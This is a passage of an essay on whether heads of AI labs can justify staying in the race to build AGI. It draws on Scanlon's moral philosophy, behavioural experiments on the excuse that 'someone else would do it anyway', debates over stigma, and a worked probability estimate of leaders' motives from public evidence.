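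Neither OpenAI's charter nor Anthropic's current policy includes the simplest promise that the leader's argument calls for, which is to stop if the other leading labs agree to stop too. Amodei would object to a promise this broad. He calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", because it would delay AI's benefits and because he thinks authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. The concern about authoritarian states is a reason to include Chinese companies in the agreement and check that they comply, but not a reason to keep going once they do. The delay to AI's benefits would still be a reason not to stop, but a leader who relies on it is no longer racing only because of its rivals.

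### Is it enough to call for rules?

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter from lab employees, called for a slowdown. Amodei took up the phrase in September and proposed that democratic countries coordinate on limits first and then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because nobody could learn much about dangerous AI from such weak models. Now he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In November he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, outside evaluators inside the labs, waiting periods for new models and limits on the pace of progress.

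A fishing boat owner can reasonably campaign for a quota and keep fishing until there is one. If other boats would catch whatever the owner left, staying in harbour would save no fish. But in the meantime, the owner shouldn't buy a bigger net, lie about how many fish are left, or lobby to weaken the quota.

Anthropic's critics say it has done the last of these. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most powerful models to take reasonable care against catastrophes and protected employees who reported dangers. An early version would also have set up a state body, the Frontier Model Division. Anthropic objected that the division had too vague a mandate and might harm start-ups and independent developers, and legislators removed the division from the bill.

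Saunders thinks this was a serious mistake. He argues that the division could have hired people who understood AI and represented the public's interests, and that it would have had no power to fine anyone. If Anthropic disliked the design, it could have suggested a better one. He also objects to Anthropic's argument that companies sceptical of catastrophic risk could choose not to guard against it "at their own peril", because a catastrophe would endanger everyone and legal liability would be useless if nobody survived to sue.

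After further amendments, Anthropic accepted that the bill's requirements were feasible, and Saunders sees some good faith in that. He is much harsher on OpenAI, which he accuses of scaremongering without proposing improvements. Amodei has also moved closer to Saunders's position. He opposed a federal attempt to block state AI laws in 2025, and in the November essay he says that liability alone can't ensure safety and that a federal law should generally let states go further.

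GovAI argued early in 2026 that if careful labs can't slow down alone, Anthropic must, by its own reasoning, push hard for rules that bind everyone, and that its efforts were falling short. The two essays partly address this criticism. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself, and especially that the leading company should decide how fast everyone goes. His objection is a good reason to keep Amodei from writing the rules alone, but Amodei can still ask for them.

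Campaigning for a pause can do a lot to justify staying open if it works. Suppose the leader's lab is no safer than its rivals, and its haste makes the total risk 32% if it stays open, compared with 30% if it closes. Suppose also that a coordinated pause would cut the risk to 10%, and that closing the lab would do nothing to bring one about. The lab can then justify staying open if doing so gives it enough influence to raise the chance of a pause by more than nine percentage points. That would be an extraordinary achievement for one company's lobbying, and an essay or a signature on a letter is unlikely to have nearly that much effect.

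A much safer lab doesn't need its campaign to achieve as much, because it already reduces the risk by staying in the race. But campaigning can't make up for failing in its other duties. A lab can reasonably wait for a law before making sacrifices that would achieve nothing unless every lab made them. That doesn't justify delays in letting evaluators in, telling the public what its models have done, or writing down when it would stop, since it can do all of these alone without letting a worse lab get ahead.

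## How can outsiders judge leaders they do not know?

Anyone who follows the news can find out whether a lab gave evaluators access or dropped a promise, but it is much harder to learn why. A leader might delay a launch because the model is frightening, or because the product wasn't ready anyway. Most people with strong opinions about Sam Altman or Dario Amodei have never met them, so they have to guess at their reasons from interviews, essays and old emails.

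In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon separates whether an act is permissible from what it means. In a review with the same title, Grover explains that, for Scanlon, a person's reasons rarely affect whether an act is permissible, but they do affect its meaning, which is what matters for blame. If a man saves a drowning child because he hopes to get on television, he does the right thing, but we learn something unflattering about him.

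Scanlon compares an army that bombs a military target with a terrorist group that bombs a market and kills the same number of civilians. He thinks the terrorists act wrongly because nothing they hope to achieve could justify an exception to the rule against killing. In a symposium by Scanlon and Dancy, he argues that people who think only the bombers' aims make the difference are confusing two uses of moral principles. We can use them beforehand to decide what to do, or afterwards to assess how somebody else decided.

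Suppose two leaders run identical labs in the situation described in the shutdown case. One stays in the race out of fear of rivals, and the other stays to get rich. If staying is permissible because it makes everyone five percentage points safer, Scanlon's view implies that it is permissible for both. Gardner would disagree, since he thinks an arms dealer can use a justification only if the dealer acted for that reason. Scanlon's view is more useful to a government deciding whether to close a lab, because officials can assess the danger without first determining the leader's motives.

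But motives are also evidence of what somebody will do next, and Scanlon accepts that they can matter in this way. A leader who mainly wants money will probably cut the safety budget when it gets expensive, which will raise the lab's risk above 10%. The leader's defence depends on a forecast of how the lab will behave under pressure, so outsiders can't assess it without some view of the leader's character. For this they need to know only how the leader tends to act, and past conduct is better evidence of that than what the leader says about their feelings.

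### Eight people and eight mice

Economists have tested how ordinary people behave when somebody else might do the harm anyway. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) offered 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, €10 each to agree to the gassing of healthy mice. The participants first watched a video of mice dying this way. Then 124 of them each decided alone about one mouse. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. If even one member agreed, all eight mice died, but only those who agreed got the €10. Nobody knew what the others were choosing.

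Of the people who decided alone, 46.0% took the money. In the groups, 58.6% did. If grouping people made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in 25, so the result is respectable but not overwhelming. Every mouse that belonged to a group died. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died, so the experiment saved some of them, but participants learned this only afterwards.)

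Nearly every group would have killed its mice even if being in a group had made nobody more selfish. If eight people each have a 54% chance of refusing, as they did when alone, all eight will refuse less than 1% of the time. A race works the same way if one lab is enough to cause a catastrophe. Four leaders who each had a 54% chance of refusing to build a dangerous AGI would all refuse only about 9% of the time.

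Falk and colleagues also asked group members how likely it was that the other seven had all refused, because their own refusal could save the mice only in that case. People who thought this less likely were more willing to take the money. A quarter of participants put the chance above 35%, but because 58.6% of people took the money, the actual chance was about 0.2%. The groups would probably have been even more selfish if their members had known this. The economists estimated that about 14% of participants would have refused whatever they thought the others were doing.

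The participants answered this question just after choosing, so those who took the money might have predicted that others would too in order to justify their own choice. A second experiment gives some evidence against this. Participants chose between €10 for themselves and a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer, and people with nothing at stake made very similar predictions to theirs about what others would do. The groups were again more selfish than individuals, and became more selfish when they played again. In a version where people chose in turn, hardly anyone gave up the money after learning that someone before them had taken it.

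Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who went to prison for helping to hide losses at the energy company Enron. He said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it".

### Knowing that it is wrong

People may be less willing to excuse an act by saying that someone else would do it anyway if everyone agrees that the act is wrong. *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) studied whether people use this excuse to justify selfish choices. An earlier version of the paper (2017) reported that people did not use the excuse when a social norm condemned the selfish act, but were more inclined to act selfishly when there was no such norm and another person could step in. The published version says only that the data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the excuse.

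*Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) found that a norm can fail completely. Five buyers and five sellers traded anonymously, and every trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 for measles vaccines. Some markets limited each person to one trade or to three, so anyone who held back reduced the damage. In others, any trader could make all fifteen trades, so someone who held back could expect someone else to make the trade. In these markets, 83% of people tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing, compared with 16% when the limit was one trade and 32% when it was three.

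The traders rated trading as about equally inappropriate in all three kinds of market, but in the last kind they traded anyway. The economists then set up markets in which everyone's moral preferences were close to the average. These markets did just as much damage, so a few ruthless people were not leading the others to behave worse. When other traders learned that many people had traded in an earlier session, they traded more.

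Even hearing an excuse may lead people to think worse of others. In January and February 2025, for *Excuse My Behavior*, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) asked 2,414 people, chosen to represent the German population, to make choices such as a cheap flight or a more expensive train from Munich to Paris. The purchases were hypothetical, but some participants received real money for choosing the cheaper product, or had a donation made to climate projects for choosing the cleaner one. Some first read that if they didn't take the flight, someone else might. In preliminary results, statements like this led people to make more selfish choices, especially about travel and clothing, and to think that such choices were more common. When the head of a lab tells staff that rivals will build AGI regardless, the staff may come to think worse of the rivals as well as better of the lab.

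### How far do the experiments apply to executives?

None of these participants ran a company. Refusing cost them small sums, such as €10 for sparing a mouse or €25 for choosing the train, while the founder of a leading lab might give up billions and so has far more reason to want the excuse. The participants were also anonymous and could not talk to each other. A lab leader has less right to use the excuse because he or she is famous, can call the other leaders and can ask a government to impose rules on them all.

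A more important difference is that the mice gained nothing when a participant took the money. Participants could say at most that refusing would make no difference, whereas the leader in the shutdown case says that staying makes everyone safer. The experiments are therefore more relevant to a lab that is no safer than its rivals than to a safer one.

Later research has also cast doubt on an earlier experiment by Falk and Szech that many readers took as evidence that markets erode morals. In that experiment, 45.9% of people deciding alone would kill a mouse for €10, compared with 75.9% in a market. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir got the same result when they repeated it, but further tests showed that the difference arose because people in the market had decided several times and those outside it only once. *Competition and moral behavior*, a meta-analysis of forty-five experimental designs, calls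 the earlier evidence on whether competition affects morals "rather inconclusive". The effect of repetition still gives reason to worry about AI labs, which face the decision to carry on again with every new model.

In the experiments, more than half of a group of students took part in a shared harm for €10, so we can infer little about how any one student's character differs from other people's from the fact that they took part. We can probably infer just as little about many people who work at AI labs from the fact that they work there. We can infer more about the labs' leaders, because very few people have ever tried to run an AI lab.

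### What drives the people at the top?

Häggström warns that speculating about other people's psychology is "fraught and potentially uncharitable". He does so briefly anyway, because the heads of the leading labs are among the most powerful people in the world and the rest of us need to understand them. He concludes that they know about the danger. In 2023 Altman repeatedly described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and he, Amodei and Demis Hassabis all signed a public statement about the risk of extinction.

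Häggström suggests four other explanations, and thinks that all of them contribute to the race. They are hard to tell apart in an interview, but they predict different behaviour:

| Häggström's explanation | What a leader driven mainly by it would probably do |
|---|---|
| "If we don't do it, someone else will" | Agree to stop if every rival stops too |
| Humanity needs our company to get there first | Try to prove that the lab is safer, and resist helping any rival |
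| We can handle it | Treat each warning as an engineering problem and keep to the schedule |
| Short-term business incentives | Support safety measures until they cost the company customers |

He illustrates the first with Altman's 2019 remark that "technology happens because it is possible", which resembles something Robert Oppenheimer said about scientific discovery. He thinks the first and last explanations together amount to antisocial behaviour, like always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, and he does not offer any of the explanations as an excuse.

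A leader may also be wrong about their own motives. Someone who stands to make billions by staying in the race has a strong incentive to believe that rivals are reckless, and may sincerely report a fear they would not have without the money. In the second mouse-style experiment, with the charity, participants' beliefs about each other were no more convenient than those of bystanders. This is a reason not to assume that leaders deceive themselves, although the participants had only €10 at stake. Since even an honest leader might not know their own motives, outsiders should give more weight to the behaviour in the right-hand column than to the leader's explanation of it.

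### Should working on AGI carry a stigma?

Some critics think this caution about motives is misplaced. If the labs really are risking the lives of everybody's children, they argue, it is odd to discuss the matter politely over dinner with the people responsible. They add that years of friendly persuasion have not slowed the race, and that societies have always enforced their most important rules by shaming people who break them. They want working in AI to become as disreputable as working for a tobacco company. They suspect that many people who fear AI hold back because they have friends at the labs. Some of these critics would offer a way back to anyone who resigned and told the public what they had seen.

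Smoking kills roughly eight million people a year, so the leader's lab, with a 2.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, accounts for as many expected deaths as 25 years of smoking. That makes it hard to explain why a job in tobacco should be shameful and a job at the lab prestigious. But the leader says that people would be in more danger if the lab closed, which a tobacco company can't say about its customers. If that is true, the lab prevents more deaths than it causes. The comparison is therefore strongest against a lab that is no safer than its rivals, or one that hides what it knows, as tobacco companies did for decades.

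Opponents of the stigma reply that most people at the labs are ordinary people with a vague story about doing good, or principled people trying hard to do it. They argue that calling these people evil leads to bad predictions. If lab staff wanted to hurt people, it would be hard to explain why so many of them signed the July letter, or why Coxon left before any of his Anthropic shares vested. Opponents add that people who aren't evil could also destroy the world. They also worry that staff who feel insulted will stop listening, particularly if critics compare them to Nazi officials.

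The critics answer part of this well by pointing out that many people who took part in terrible things were kind to their families and thought they were doing their duty. Decency at home therefore does not settle whether someone deserves blame. A person can also deserve blame without being evil, because carelessness about whether their work might kill everyone is bad enough.

One compromise is to condemn a leader's work but be much slower to condemn their character. You can tell a friend that their project is appalling without calling them an appalling person. Criticizing the project gives the friend something to change, and you can defend the criticism with evidence about the project. Calling someone an appalling person is a claim about how they would behave in other situations, and a stranger seldom has the evidence to make it. If the claim is false, you have also harmed someone who didn't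 deserve it.

It is uncertain whether stigma would slow the labs down. If Bartling and Özdemir are right, a clear norm against building AGI could make it harder for labs to use the excuse that someone else will build it anyway. The traders studied by Ziegler and colleagues ignored a norm that most of them accepted, but they were anonymous, so nobody could refuse to hire them or exclude them socially. Stigma might work better on well-known executives.

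Stigma could also change who works at the labs. Ziegler and colleagues cite an experiment in which morally questionable tasks came to pay more and people sorted themselves by their willingness to do them. If the most conscientious researchers leave first, the labs might have to pay more and work more slowly, but the people who stay will care less about the danger. Stigma that falls hardest on the most reckless lab would reduce this problem compared with stigma that treats every lab alike, because conscientious people could move to a safer lab.

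### Watch what they give up

Some observers suggest judging leaders by what they do when their stated values conflict with keeping power, rather than by what they ultimately want. Funding safety research that also improves the product reveals very little, because almost every leader will do it. Leaders reveal more when safety or outside control would make them lose money, influence or a place at the front. These choices are likely to become more common as the race gets closer, because a lab can nearly always gain some ground by being less careful.

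Anthropic's founders, for example, let a trust choose most of the directors but kept a majority of the votes. By this test they did better than founders who give up nothing, but worse than if they had let the trust halt training.

The test is imperfect because giving up power is not always admirable. If a leader's lab is the safest, handing its lead to a reckless rival would put everyone in more danger. The test works best when the sacrifice doesn't benefit anyone worse, such as when a leader lets an independent body block a launch or supports a law that binds every lab equally. Competence also matters, because a modest leader who misreads the evidence could be as dangerous as an ambitious one who reads it well.

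Another proposal is that people who put everyone at risk owe their critics a public answer, because the public can't opt out of that risk the way employees and customers can usually leave a company. On this view, a leader with that kind of power should at least publicly debate well-informed people who think it is being misused, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks and has warned that AI could wipe out humanity.

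A chief executive has reason to answer critics personally, because an employee can't explain why the leader chose to carry on, or promise to change course if the critics turn out to be right. The usual objection is that a chief executive's job is to run the company, and that someone else on the staff can debate the critics. That is reasonable for technical questions, which a researcher may answer better. Even a leader who meets critics in person hasn't given them much of an answer if they listen politely and then do exactly what they had already planned.

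### A verdict from the public record

Suppose an outsider knows five things about the leader in the shutdown case. The leader signed a letter calling for regulation. They delayed a launch at great cost, but dropped a promise to pause once it became inconvenient. They published an outside report that criticised the lab, and they still own shares worth billions. The outsider starts out thinking the leader is as likely to mainly want to prevent a catastrophe as to mainly want money or power.

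The outsider can then ask how likely each kind of leader would be to do each of these things. All the percentages in the table are guesses, and the last column shows how the outsider's opinion changes as the evidence accumulates:

| Public evidence | Likelihood if the leader mainly wants safety | Likelihood if the leader mainly wants money or power | Chance that the leader mainly wants safety |
|---|---|---|---|
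| Signs the letter | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Delays the launch | 60% | 20% | 77% |
| Drops the promise | 30% | 60% | 63% |
| Publishes the critical report | 60% | 30% | 77% |
| Keeps the shares | 90% | 100% | 75% |

The letter hardly matters, because signing it required no sacrifice. The shares hardly matter either, because nearly every founder keeps theirs. They are a good reason not to take the leader's word about the rivals, but not much evidence of greed. The delay matters most. If a leader who wanted power had a 40% chance of delaying the launch, perhaps for the good publicity, the final figure would fall from 75% to 60%. The calculation also treats the five pieces of evidence as independent, which they may not be if the same public relations team advised on all of them.

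A 25% or 40% chance that a leader is motivated by money or power doesn't justify calling them greedy, but it is far too high for anyone to trust them with eight billion lives on their word alone. Similarly, you can refuse to lend a stranger your savings without accusing them of being a thief.

Outsiders can say more about a leader's acts than about the leader's motives. Dropping a promise is wrong unless the leader has a good enough reason, and outsiders can examine the reason the leader gives without knowing whether it is the real one. They can also criticise a leader who says that the lab is three times safer than its rivals but has never published a comparison. People in danger have a claim to see the evidence, and a leader can publish most of it without revealing how to build the model.

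To decide whether staying in the race is permissible, the outsider needs to know whether the lab really is safer. Suppose again that the lab adds two points of risk through haste. Staying lowers the risk by three points if the leader's figures are right, and raises it by two if the lab is no safer than its rivals. So staying reduces the risk on average only if the leader's figures have more than a 40% chance of being right.

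A stranger has little reason to put the chance that high. At most one of the four labs can be much safer than all the others, so without further evidence, each lab's claim to be that lab has at most a 25% chance of being true. At 25%, staying adds an average of 0.75 percentage points to the risk, or 60 million expected deaths. The leader's record could raise this chance. If a safer lab would be twice as likely as another lab to have such a record, the chance rises to 40%, at which staying leaves the average risk unchanged.

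So outsiders can conclude from the public evidence that the leader has not shown that carrying on is permissible. They can't conclude that carrying on is wrong, because the leader may have private evidence that the lab is safer. But if the leader keeps such evidence secret without a good reason, outsiders can blame them for that, whatever their motives for running the lab.

Other judgments require knowing the leader much better. Outsiders can't tell whether the leader privately believes the 10% figure, or would still run the lab if it made no money. They also can't tell whether the leader has agonised over the decision or stopped thinking about it years ago. These facts could change how much blame the leader deserves, and even close colleagues might get them wrong. The leader can make their motives easier to judge by publicly promising to close the lab if all three rivals close theirs.
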